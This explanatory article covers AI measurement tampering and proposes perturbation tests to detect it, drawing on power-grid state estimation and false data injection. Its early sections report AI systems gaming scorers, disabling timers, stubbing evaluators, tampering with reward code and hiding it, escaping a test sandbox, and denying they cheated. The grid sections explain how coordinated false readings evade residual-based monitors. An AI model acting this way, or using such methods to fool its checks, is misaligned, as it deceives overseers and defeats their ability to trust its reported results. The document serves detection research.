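# Detecting measurement tampering by checking whether observations stay consistent under perturbation

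## Measurement tampering and the proposal to catch it by perturbation

Measurement tampering happens when an AI system corrupts the measurements people use to judge its work, so that a bad outcome looks good. The concern comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which an AI tries many actions, gets a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned the most. The reward has to come from something a computer can read, such as a camera feed, an electricity meter or the result of a software test. An AI that can alter these measurements can earn the reward without doing the job.

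The standard example is a diamond in a vault. It comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. An AI runs the vault's machinery and earns its reward if the cameras in the room still show the diamond. The owner cares about the diamond itself, but the AI earns the same reward whether it traps a burglar or lets the burglar take the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI may well know that the diamond is gone, and the report's title refers to the problem of getting at that knowledge when the owner has only the cameras.

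ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, explains why faking an image of the diamond takes some work. The fake has to reproduce a pattern of millions of pixels, the views from different cameras must fit a single object, and the object has to look the same from one moment to the next. ARC also sketches a toy version that a researcher could build, in which a robot pushes rocks and a diamond around a grid. The diamond starts on a pressure plate that reports the weight on top of it, and two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them. After 200 time steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid.

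The robot can wall the robber in, or it can let the diamond be stolen, push diamond-coloured objects in front of both cameras and slide something of the right weight onto the plate. In the second case, all three readings are misleading but agree with one another. Altering several measurements together so that they stay consistent is called coordinated tampering, and it is much harder to notice than one broken camera.

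### What counts as tampering

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without achieving what the designers meant the reward to represent. NIST, the US government's standards institute, treats it as a long-known problem of task design, in which training settles on an unintended solution that scores well. Measurement tampering is reward hacking that corrupts the measurements. The AI might stage what the sensor records, interfere with the device, or change the data on the way to the overseer, the person or system (possibly another AI) that judges whether the AI achieved the intended outcome.

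An accidental sensor fault can produce the same false reading. Suppose a cable works loose and one of the vault's cameras freezes on its last frame. If the diamond is stolen an hour later, that camera will still show it in place. But the fault is unrelated to the theft and could as easily have made a safe diamond look stolen, and the second camera will probably contradict the first. Engineers rely on such contradictions when they compare redundant sensors (more than they strictly need) to find a faulty one. A tamperer, by contrast, chooses which way the readings err and can make them agree.

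An AI can also exploit a poor proxy without tampering with any sensor. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a well-known case in which an AI learned to play a boat-racing game that gave points for checkpoints along the course. The AI never finished the race and instead circled the checkpoints endlessly, because that scored higher. The designers had picked the wrong thing to count, so checking the score counter, which worked perfectly, would not have helped them.

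The border between these two is not always sharp. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts another early example, in which a simulated claw had to grasp a ball while a human watched and judged. The claw learned to hover in front of the ball so that it seemed to hold it from the observer's angle. Nobody altered the view, but the ball looking grasped was no longer evidence that it was, just as looking like a diamond is no longer evidence of a diamond once a replica sits in the vault. ARC's grid counts staged scenes like this as sensor tampering, which makes sense here because the overseer cares whether the reading still carries the information it used to.

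The last related problem is reward tampering, where the AI changes the reward itself. Anthropic compares it to an employee who breaks into the payroll system and adds a zero to their monthly salary. In the vault example, the diamond could be gone and every camera could accurately show an empty pedestal, while the AI edits the reward calculated from the footage. Checking the cameras would not reveal this tampering because they would be working correctly.

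Anthropic researchers produced this behaviour in a deliberately artificial experiment. They trained a model in a series of environments that rewarded cheating, first by flattering a user's political views and later by falsifying checklists, and then gave it access to a copy of its own training code. The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and concealed the tampering in seven of them. A comparison model without this training made no attempt to tamper in 100,000 trials. The experiment dates from 2024 and the model had been told it was in training, so the results show that the behaviour can arise but are weak evidence of how often it arises now.

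The categories are less distinct in software, where a short scoring program may take the measurement and assign the reward in the same few lines. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, distinguish two common cheats on programming tasks. An agent can game the proxy by hardcoding answers to the known test cases, or tamper with the measurement by editing the test files. They detected tampering partly by checking whether the files had changed. An overseer with physical sensors rarely has such a simple check, because an agent can put a photograph in front of a camera without altering the camera itself.

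### Documented cases

The clearest cases come from software, where the instruments are timers, comparisons and scoring programs. METR, which independently evaluates AI models, found several while testing OpenAI's o3. In one, described in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the task was to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The scorer checked whether the kernel's output matched a known correct answer and timed how long the kernel took.

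o3's program did two things. It searched through the scorer's own running code, found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled synchronisation. A graphics chip works separately from the processor that keeps the time, so a fair measurement has to wait until the chip has finished. With the waiting disabled, the clock stopped almost at once. The kernel appeared to be correct and almost infinitely fast.

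This is perhaps the published case closest to the vault. The timer still returned numbers, but they no longer measured the work. The model also had to satisfy two measurements, speed and correctness, and a fast wrong answer would presumably have scored no higher than a slow right one. In a second case, o3 returned an object that overrode the equality test, so any comparison of its output with the correct answer returned "identical". It gave the object the right shape and data type so that it would pass the scorer's simpler checks too.

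In a third case of tampering, o3 was given a set of programming-contest problems and replaced the function that evaluates solutions with a stub that always reported success. The first stub had the wrong type for the scoring script and caused an error. o3 diagnosed the error, rewrote the stub, submitted a trivial program for every problem and printed an accuracy of 100%.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine far too strong for them. o3 edited the file that stored the board. It hacked the environment in 88% of its runs and won no game fairly, while the earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. It is debatable whether this counts as measurement tampering, because the game existed only as a file, so the file was both the record of the result and the game itself.

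Did the models misunderstand what people wanted? Sometimes, perhaps. But after o3 had produced its plan for the fast kernel, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Telling it not to cheat made little difference either. On one optimisation task METR tried several wordings, 20 runs each, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to reward hack:

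| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per wording, the gap between 80% and 70% is two runs, so the table is not good evidence that any of these instructions worked.

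Larger incidents followed in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

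### How common it is in late 2026

The rate of reward hacking depends heavily on the task. In its 2025 tests, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on a large set of software tasks and in roughly 30% of its runs on a smaller set of AI research tasks. On one of those research tasks, o3 cheated in every run. METR suspected that the rates differed partly because the model could read the whole scoring function in the research tasks, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to try. The research tasks were also harder.

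Some evidence from 2026 also links cheating to task difficulty. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. At least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours involved cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the task or appear to do so. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. According to Rogero's summary of the results, some models that behave well on the standard tasks start to hack on harder variants. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier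 AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

The most recent comparison across models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures taken directly from the tracker with tracker figures that Faisal reports.

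| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

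The small differences near the top mean little. The confidence interval around Claude Opus 5.5's 4.1%, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large for such noise to explain, so any single figure for "how often AI cheats" is of little use. It is also unclear whether the problem shrinks or grows as models improve. Rogero found three studies that compared more and less capable models. Two found more cheating among the more capable ones, each with one developer's models as an exception, and the third found less.

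All of these numbers also overstate measurement tampering, because they count cheating in general. Gray Swan's benchmark includes scorer tampering, but also reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using, which was bad behaviour but didn't make any measurement false.

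*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public user complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 45 of them (1.2%) as test tampering and 87 (2.4%) as metric spoofing, compared with 622 (17.2%) as destructive actions. The complaints are unverified, and the percentages are shares of complaints, not rates per task. They suggest that users notice tampering much less often than other trouble, though users would fail to notice tampering that succeeded.

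### The proposal

Most of the cases above came to light because somebody read a transcript or questioned an absurd score. METR selected runs with suspiciously high scores, had a second model read through others, and reviewed the flagged runs by hand. Each method missed cases that the other caught. Detection was much easier because o3 described its tricks openly in its output. METR warned that this may not last, because if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they discourage cheating somewhat but also reward whatever cheating the monitor misses.

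So it would be useful to have a check on the measurements themselves that doesn't depend on what the AI writes about them. One candidate is the perturbation test, in which the overseer makes a small change to the world, predicts how untampered sensors would respond, and compares the prediction with the actual readings.

ARC's pressure plate can illustrate the check, using invented numbers. Suppose the plate reads 20 grams with the diamond on it, and its readings normally vary by about 0.1 grams. The overseer adds a 5-gram weight, which should raise the reading to about 25 grams. If the AI has already replaced the live signal with a constant 20, the reading stays at 20. This is 5 grams too low, fifty times the usual error, so the overseer raises an alarm.

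Cameras allow a more detailed check. If the overseer moves a lamp a known distance, the shadows and glints should shift in every picture, by a different amount in each because the cameras view the room from different angles. The laws of optics determine all of these shifts together, and a looped recording would show none of them.

The comparison needs a threshold because even untampered readings never match a prediction exactly. Raising the threshold lowers the false alarm rate, which is how often the overseer flags untampered readings, but it also makes the overseer miss more small falsifications. The overseer also needs a model of how the readings depend on the world that is accurate enough to predict their response to the change, and it must be able to make the change by a means the AI does not control.

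An overseer who only watches can check whether the readings agree with one another, but a tamperer with enough time can prepare readings that do, as the robot on the grid did with its coloured objects and its weight. In the perturbation test, the overseer chooses a small change to the world and when to make it, then checks whether the readings change to match. The hope is that readings falsified for the old situation will not fit the new one, although an AI that notices the change might work out the right response and fake that too.

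Electric power grids are the best-studied comparison. A transmission grid has many meters, more than its operators strictly need, that send readings of voltage and power flow to a control room. These readings must fit well-understood physical laws. For example, the current that flows into a junction must flow out again, so a false reading at one meter tends to conflict with the readings around it. Control-room software has used such conflicts for decades to find faulty meters. Since the late 2000s, engineers have also published a large open literature on false data injection, in which an attacker deliberately alters readings, sometimes changing many together so that they stay consistent. The attacker in those papers is usually a human intruder with partial knowledge of the network, whereas the AI in the vault runs the building. But the overseer's problem has the same form, and some of the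 same engineers have tried the same remedy, which they call moving target defence. They change the grid's physical settings on purpose and check whether the meters respond as the physics predicts.

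## How redundant sensors expose a false reading

The operators of a transmission grid need to know how much power each line carries, whether any line is near its limit, and what would happen if a line or generator failed. Kundur, in *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid*, calls a normally running grid secure if it would keep running normally after such a failure, and insecure otherwise. An insecure grid can look fine until a failure happens, so control-room staff calculate the effects of possible failures in advance and adjust the generators if any of those failures would disrupt normal operation. These calculations start from the grid's present condition, so their accuracy depends on how well the operators know that condition.

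The standard way to get that knowledge goes back to *Power System Static-State Estimation, Part I* (Schweppe and Wildes, 1970), which defined the state of a grid as the voltage magnitude and angle at every bus. A bus is a junction where lines, generators and customers connect, and the angle measures how far its alternating voltage runs ahead of or behind the voltage at another bus. Together with the layout and electrical properties of the lines, the magnitudes and angles determine every power flow in the network. Only differences between angles matter, so engineers set the angle at one reference bus to zero, which leaves 2N − 1 unknowns in a grid with N buses.

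The usual meters do not report angles. *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (Teixeira, Dán and colleagues, 2010) lists what the control room receives: power flowing along lines, power entering or leaving the network at a bus, and voltage magnitudes, all with some error. Schweppe and Wildes proposed an algorithm that estimates the state from these redundant readings, a process called state estimation. It gives operators the missing angles, and the surplus readings let them check the meters against one another.

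### Fitting a state to the readings

A network of three buses, with identical lines joining each pair, is enough to show how this works. In *Normalized Deleted Residual Test for Identifying Interacting Bad Data*, Salehi Dobakhshari, Terzija and Azizi (2022) use this textbook example to study faulty readings. They assume the voltage magnitudes are known and take bus 1 as the reference, so the only unknowns are the angles θ₂ and θ₃ at buses 2 and 3.

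In the usual simplified model, the power along a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. For these lines, the factor is 10 in the scaled units engineers use. A meter on the line from bus 2 to bus 3 should therefore read 10θ₂ − 10θ₃, and a meter for the total power entering the network at bus 1 should read −10θ₂ − 10θ₃. The example's six meters give six such equations in two unknowns.

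In general, the equations take the form

z = Hx + e

where z lists the m readings, x lists the n unknowns that make up the state, and e lists the measurement errors. The matrix H is the measurement model, which says what each meter should read in a given state. It has one row per meter, and the row for the line from bus 2 to bus 3 is (10, −10). The equations for a real grid also contain sines and cosines of the angles, so full-scale software starts from a trial state, uses a linear approximation around it, solves for a better state and repeats until the answer settles.

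Because of the errors, no state will normally fit every reading. Weighted least squares picks the state that minimises

J(x) = Σ (zᵢ − (Hx)ᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the i-th meter's error, roughly its typical size. Dividing by σᵢ² makes the accurate meters count for more. A meter with half the typical error carries four times the weight.

Setting the derivative of J to zero gives the best-fitting state, written x̂:

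x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a diagonal matrix of the weights 1/σᵢ². Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that two other common statistical criteria lead to the same formula when the errors are normally distributed with mean zero. If several equally accurate meters read one quantity directly, H is a column of ones and the formula reduces to the average of their readings.

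The residual, r = z − Hx̂, is the difference between the readings z and the values Hx̂ that the best-fitting state x̂ predicts for them. Bad-data detection, the routine check for faulty meters, uses these residuals. Operators can run it without knowing the true state, as long as they have a correct measurement matrix H and a fair idea of how noisy the meters are.

### Raising the alarm

Suppose three meters read the same quantity, whose true value is 10, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. One meter breaks and reads 13, while the other two read exactly 10. The estimate is the average, 11, so the residuals are 2, −1 and −1. Squaring each residual and dividing by the variance, 0.01, gives 400, 100 and 100, so their sum, J, is 600.

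The chi-square test checks whether noise alone could plausibly make J this large. If every meter works and the noise is normally distributed, J follows a chi-square distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, the number of readings minus the number of unknowns, and its average is also m − n. With three readings and one unknown, J should average 2 and exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. An overseer who accepts a 5% false alarm rate can therefore set the threshold at 5.99. The broken meter produces a J about a hundred times higher.

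A smaller fault would be harder to catch. If the broken meter were off by only 0.3, three times the usual noise, J would exceed 5.99 in about 58% of cases. Raising the threshold to 9.21 would cut the false alarm rate to 1%, but the test would catch this fault only about 35% of the time. A control room that ran the test every five minutes would get about 14 false alarms a day at the lower threshold and three at the higher one.

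The test works the same way on larger networks. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) applies it to a standard 14-bus test grid with 41 degrees of freedom, where the 5% threshold is 56.9. *Bad Data Detection*, a page in the manual for Oracle's utility software, gives an example with 500 degrees of freedom and a threshold of about 553. At that threshold, a J of 480 passes and a J of 610 suggests a faulty reading. The test flags only high values of J because a broken meter normally makes the fit worse.

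A single fault does get harder to detect as the network grows, because J adds up the noise of every working meter and the fault has to stand out against the total. In *Bad Data Analysis for Power System State Estimation*, Handschin, Schweppe and colleagues (1975) studied a 25-bus network with 115 readings and 49 unknowns, where the power meters had a standard deviation of 2 megawatts. A line-flow reading had to be wrong by 20 megawatts, ten times the standard deviation, for the test to have a 90% chance of detecting the fault. If the faulty reading stayed in, the estimate of the flow on that line would be wrong by about 11 megawatts. An operator who found that unacceptable could install more meters or tolerate more false alarms.

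### Finding the faulty meter

J is a single number for the whole network, so the operator can't use it to work out which meter to distrust. In the three-meter example, the faulty meter is the one with the largest residual, but this isn't always the case. A faulty reading pulls the estimate towards itself, which makes its own residual smaller, and this effect is much stronger for some readings than for others.

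The residuals depend on the errors through the equation

r = Se, where S = I − H(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW

and I is the identity matrix. The diagonal entry Sᵢᵢ is the share of a meter's error that shows up in its own residual. The rest goes into the estimate. With three identical meters the share is two thirds, which is why an error of 3 left a residual of 2 and moved the estimate by 1. For the line-flow meter in the 25-bus network the share was 0.43, so the other 57% of a 20-megawatt error, or about 11 megawatts, ended up in the estimate.

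The largest normalised residual test corrects for this. It divides each residual by the standard deviation that noise alone would give it:

normalised residual = |rᵢ| / (σᵢ√Sᵢᵢ)

Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues use a threshold of 3, which a normalised residual exceeds only about 0.3% of the time when all the meters work. In the three-meter example, the broken meter has a normalised residual of 24.5 and the other two have 12.2 each. All three exceed the threshold because the false reading pulls the estimate away from the correct ones, so discarding every meter that fails the test would leave none. *Distributed Robust Power System State Estimation* (2012) describes the usual procedure, which is to discard only the worst reading, estimate the state again and repeat until no reading fails. *JuliaGrid* (2025), an open-source package for state estimation, also removes the reading with the largest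 normalised residual. One removal is enough here, since the two remaining meters agree on 10.

If only one meter is faulty and the other errors are small enough to ignore, the test provably identifies the right meter, unless another meter ties with it. Suppose meter i is wrong by an amount b and, for simplicity, all the meters are equally noisy. The residual at any meter k is then Sₖᵢb, and its normalised residual is |Sₖᵢ|b / (σ√Sₖₖ). The mathematical properties of S guarantee that |Sₖᵢ| is never larger than √(SₖₖSᵢᵢ), so no meter can have a normalised residual above b√Sᵢᵢ/σ, which is the value at the faulty meter.

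The test is also more sensitive than the chi-square test to a single faulty reading in a large network. In the 25-bus example, the 20-megawatt error that the chi-square test missed one time in ten would give a normalised residual of about 6.6, more than twice the threshold. But each extra reading adds another chance of a false alarm. With the 14-bus grid's 68 readings, a threshold of 3 could produce false alarms in up to 18% of runs.

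Handschin and colleagues recommended running the chi-square test alongside a test of individual residuals and raising the alarm if either failed. In common practice, as Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues describe it, the chi-square test comes first, and the normalised residuals are used to find the bad measurement only if that test fails. This keeps false alarms down, but individual meters go unchecked whenever the less sensitive chi-square test passes.

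### What redundancy buys

Removing meters from the three-meter example shows how much the tests depend on redundancy. One meter still reads 13, and any other remaining meters read 10.

| Meters | Estimate | Residuals | J | 5% threshold | Normalised residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 11 | 2, −1, −1 | 600 | 5.99 | 24.5, 12.2, 12.2 |
| Two | 11.5 | 1.5, −1.5 | 450 | 3.84 | 21.2, 21.2 |
| One | 13 | 0 | 0 | None | Undefined |

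With three meters, the operator can detect a false reading and identify the faulty meter. With two, J is still far above its threshold, but the normalised residuals are equal. Removing either meter would leave the other with a residual of zero, so the operator knows that one of them is wrong but can't tell which. With only one meter, the estimate always matches the reading, so the residual is zero whether the meter reads 13 or 13,000.

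A meter in a real network can be in this last position even when hundreds of others surround it. *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* (Sou, Sandberg and Johansson, 2012) defines a critical measurement as one whose loss would make it impossible to determine the whole state. Without it, the other readings leave part of the state undetermined, so any value it gives will fit some state. Its residual is therefore always zero, and tests based on residuals cannot detect a fault in it. Its diagonal entry in the matrix S is zero, and all of its error goes into the estimate. The pressure plate in ARC's toy vault would be critical in this sense if nothing else there depended on weight.

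Two measurements can also form a critical pair, meaning that the state can still be determined if one is lost but not if both are. A fault in such a pair raises the alarm without showing which meter caused it, as in the two-meter row of the table.

The ratio of readings to unknowns across a whole grid is a poor guide to how well its meters can be checked. The 25-bus network had 2.3 readings for every unknown, but Handschin and colleagues concluded that more depended on local redundancy, which counts only the readings and unknowns at a bus and its near neighbours. A bad reading mostly disturbs the residuals close to it, so extra meters far away do little to expose it.

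Grid operators write redundancy into their rules. ERCOT's *State Estimator and Telemetry Standards* (2017), which apply to most of Texas, let the operator require enough meters at certain substations that it can still determine the power flow after losing any single pair of power readings. To be sure of locating a faulty reading, the operator would need another layer of redundancy, like the third meter in the example.

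### When errors agree with one another

The normalised residual test provably identifies the faulty meter when there is only one. The proof extends to several faults if they are far enough apart in the network that they barely affect one another's residuals. Engineers call faults interacting when their residuals are strongly correlated, and conforming when the false readings also satisfy the circuit equations between them.

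The three-bus network shows what can go wrong. Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues falsify two of its six readings by 0.1 each: the flow on the line from bus 3 to bus 2, metered at bus 3, and the total power entering the network at bus 3.

| Meter | True value | Reading | Normalised residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow from bus 1 to bus 3 | 0.634 | 0.634 | 3.2 |
| Flow from bus 2 to bus 1 | −0.666 | −0.666 | 2.7 |
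| Flow from bus 2 to bus 3 | −0.034 | −0.034 | 5.8 |
| Flow from bus 3 to bus 2 | 0.034 | **0.134** | 5.6 |
| Power entering at bus 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Power entering at bus 3 | −0.6 | **−0.5** | 2.8 |

The power entering at bus 3 must equal the power that leaves it along the two lines. The false readings pass this check, because −0.634 + 0.134 = −0.5. The meter on the line from bus 1 has not been tampered with, but its reading is as consistent with the false pair as it would be with the true values.

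The chi-square test still detects a problem because the false readings are inconsistent with readings from meters elsewhere. J is about 68, far above the 5% threshold of 9.49 for four degrees of freedom. But the largest normalised residual, 5.8, belongs to the untampered meter at the other end of the line between buses 2 and 3. The standard procedure would discard that meter's reading first and keep both false readings for the next round.

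Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues propose deleting suspect readings one at a time and recalculating the residuals. Deleting the false reading of the power entering at bus 3 removes the error that agreed with the other false reading, whose normalised residual then rises from 5.6 to 7.7. The accurate meter's residual never exceeds 6.7, whichever other reading is deleted, so comparing the residuals now identifies a false reading. This method depends on the errors agreeing only in pairs. They assume that three interacting faults are unlikely, which is reasonable if faults happen by chance.

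Faulty readings can agree with each other even when nobody has tampered with them. Handschin and colleagues gave several reasons for this in 1975. All the readings from one switchyard may travel over the same communication channel. Several power meters may also depend on the same voltage transformer, which scales a line's high voltage down to a level a meter can handle. For example, 60 megawatts might flow into a bus along one line and leave along two others as 40 and 20. If the meters on all three lines share a transformer that reads 5% low, they show 57, 38 and 19, which still balance even though all three are wrong.

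In one experiment, two neighbouring line-flow readings were each made wrong by 20 megawatts. Ordinary least squares spread the errors across the residuals of other meters, while fitting rules that limit the influence of very large residuals located both faults clearly. But these rules also failed when every line-flow reading at one bus was set to zero. The false readings were consistent with one another, because flows of zero also balance, and there were too many of them for the accurate meters nearby to outweigh.

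They expected that some cases would always need an almost exhaustive search, in which the software removes different combinations of readings until the rest agree. This soon takes a lot of computation, because the 115 readings in their network form 6,555 pairs, about 247,000 triples and about 153 million sets of five. In a comment printed with the paper, engineers at the Electricity Commission of New South Wales suggested relying on people instead. They thought detection mattered most, since a system operator, once alerted, was perhaps the best judge of which reading was bad.

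By the mid-1980s, engineers had developed more selective searches. One approach selects a set of suspect readings and tests each statistically, and another treats the choice of readings to discard as an optimisation problem. Both can find interacting faults that the simpler procedure cannot. But as Liu, Ning and Reiter observe, both still use the size of the residuals to decide whether to look for bad readings. If several errors together fit the measurement model, whether by accident or by design, the residuals stay small and neither method looks for them.

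## Coordinated false readings that fit the model

Independent faults rarely produce errors that fit the measurement model, because several meters would have to be wrong by matching amounts. But someone who alters readings on purpose can choose the amounts. In 2009, Liu and colleagues showed which amounts leave every residual unchanged, a result that takes two lines to prove. They extended the work in 2011, and much of the later research on false data injection starts from their result.

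### Why the residuals do not change

Let a be the list of amounts that a tamperer adds to the readings, with a zero for every meter left alone. The control room receives z + a in place of z. Now suppose that

a = Hc

for some list c of n numbers, one for each unknown in the state. The estimate and the residual become

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimated state moves by c, but the residuals don't change. The chi-square test and the normalised residual test both use the residuals, so their results don't change either. Such false data are stealthy, meaning they raise the alarm no more often than untampered readings do.

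Hc is also how much the readings would change if the state actually changed by c. The false readings are therefore the same as those untampered meters would have sent, noise included, if the grid had been in state x + c, so a better search for outliers wouldn't detect them. The operator would need some other reason to doubt x + c, or another source of information.

False data that do not have the form Hc always change the residuals, though the change is sometimes too small to distinguish from noise.

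In the three-meter example, where the true value is 10, Hc simply adds the same number to every reading. Each altered meter reads 13.

| Meters altered | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | J | Normalised residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 13, 10, 10 | 11 | 2, −1, −1 | 600 | 24.5, 12.2, 12.2 |
| Two | 13, 13, 10 | 12 | 1, 1, −2 | 600 | 12.2, 12.2, 24.5 |
| Three | 13, 13, 13 | 13 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

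J is as high with two altered meters as with one, so the operator still gets an alarm. But the unaltered meter now has the largest normalised residual. The usual procedure discards it, finds that the other two agree, and gives an estimate of 13, which is further from the true value than the original estimate of 12. The original residuals would be the same if the true value were 13 and the third meter read 3 too low.

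Changing all three readings by the same amount triggers no alarm. The residuals are exactly zero only because the example leaves out noise. If the untampered readings were 10.1, 9.9 and 10, adding 3 to each would give 13.1, 12.9 and 13, and the residuals would stay at 0.1, −0.1 and 0.

A few untampered meters can be enough to make coordinated false readings inconsistent with the model. In the three-bus network, the chi-square test detected the pair of false readings because the untampered meters on the two lines that meet at bus 1 fixed both unknown angles, so no state could have produced all six readings.

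### What the simulations found

Liu and colleagues tried the idea on five standard test grids with 9 to 300 buses. They used the linear model, with meters for the power on every line and entering at every bus. The largest grid had 1,122 readings for 300 unknowns.

In the first test, the tamperer controlled a random set of meters and succeeded if any stealthy false data existed that altered only those meters. With 30% of the meters, the tamperer succeeded in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus grid and about 10% on the 118-bus grid. Almost every trial succeeded once the share passed 40% on the larger grid and 60% on the smaller one. Changing one chosen angle by a chosen amount was harder. On both grids, the tamperer needed about 70% of the meters to succeed in more than 60% of trials.

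A tamperer who could choose which meters to alter needed far fewer, and four were enough to create some undetected error in each of the five grids. In the 300-bus grid, changing any one chosen angle took at most 27 meters, or 2.4% of the total, and changing ten took between 60 and 140.

These numbers are small because the angle at one bus affects only the readings near it. If the false state differs from the true one at a single bus, most of the grid's meters would read the same in both states, so the tamperer doesn't need to change them. The 300-bus grid had 3.7 readings for every unknown, but those far from the altered bus didn't help detect the tampering. The four-meter result is weak evidence of damage, however, since a wrong angle at one minor bus may not matter.

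The false data also don't have to fit the model perfectly. In the three-meter example, readings of 13.1, 13 and 12.9 would pass even if the untampered readings were all 10, because they differ from one another no more than noisy readings would. The 2011 paper examined how much error a tamperer could introduce this way by altering at most 10% of the meters when no exact fit was possible. The possible errors were small for every unknown in the 118-bus grid, but considerably larger for a few unknowns in the 300-bus grid.

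All of this assumes that the tamperer knows H and can change the readings. To know H, they need the current layout of the grid and the current electrical properties of its lines. The layout changes with daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and normally only the control centre has the up-to-date version. Many of the meters are inside guarded substations, although a tamperer could also alter the readings on their way to the control centre.

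Liu and colleagues became more cautious in their claims about the danger. In 2009, they warned that undetected errors might grow in later calculations and have catastrophic effects, even if such attacks were difficult to launch. Two years later, they concluded that real-world constraints strictly limit the attacks, which "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids". They also pointed out that people usually make control-room decisions, and that an experienced operator might notice something odd.

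### Does the result hold on a real grid?

The proof depends on the linear model, but real grids run on alternating current, and their equations are not linear. On a line without losses, power varies with the sine of the angle difference between the line's ends. If a line's flow is 10 times that sine, the linear model predicts that increasing the difference by 0.1 radians adds 1.0 to the flow. By the sine formula, the same increase adds 0.998 if the difference starts at zero, but only 0.852 if it starts at 0.5. The false reading an attacker needs therefore depends on the grid's actual state.

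Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015), in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, give the corresponding condition for the full model. Without noise, the readings must equal h(x + c), where h represents the nonlinear equations that replace H. False data based on the linear model don't meet this condition exactly, and the residual test detects them when c is too large. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (2013) describes tampering with a full alternating-current estimator as much harder, partly because the tamperer also needs to know the estimated state.

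Teixeira and colleagues tested how large coordinated false changes can be and still go undetected. They used real control-room software, which monitored a virtual network of 27 buses using nonlinear equations. They targeted the reading for a line designed to carry about 260 megawatts between two substations, and altered seven readings together by amounts that fitted a simplified linear model.

| Error added to the target reading (MW) | Resulting shift in the software's estimate (MW) | Contingency warnings |
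|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 |
| 50 | 51.0 | 2 |
| 100 | 101.5 | 10 |
| 150 | 152.3 | 27 |
| 200 | No solution | – |

When they altered the target reading alone, the software detected and removed the false reading once its error exceeded 30 megawatts. Coordinated false readings set off no bad-data alarm even when the target reading was off by 150 megawatts, more than half the line's capacity. At 200 megawatts the software could no longer estimate the system's state, which would presumably get an operator's attention.

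The last column counts warnings about what would happen if a piece of equipment failed. These rose from 2 to 27, although the real grid had not changed. The false data made the grid look increasingly dangerous without giving any reason to suspect the meters, so an operator might have acted on it.

*Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) also tested false data based on the linear model against an alternating-current estimator, which detected the false data only 20% of the time in one simulated case. On this evidence, the nonlinear equations limit the size of a stealthy error, but the limit can be high.

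#### When the tamperer's model is wrong

A tamperer with an inaccurate model, H̃, would add H̃c to the readings instead of Hc. The Hc part of this doesn't affect the residuals, but the rest, (H̃ − H)c, changes them by S(H̃ − H)c, where S is the matrix that turns errors into residuals. The change therefore depends on how wrong the tamperer's model is and how far the tamperer tries to move the state.

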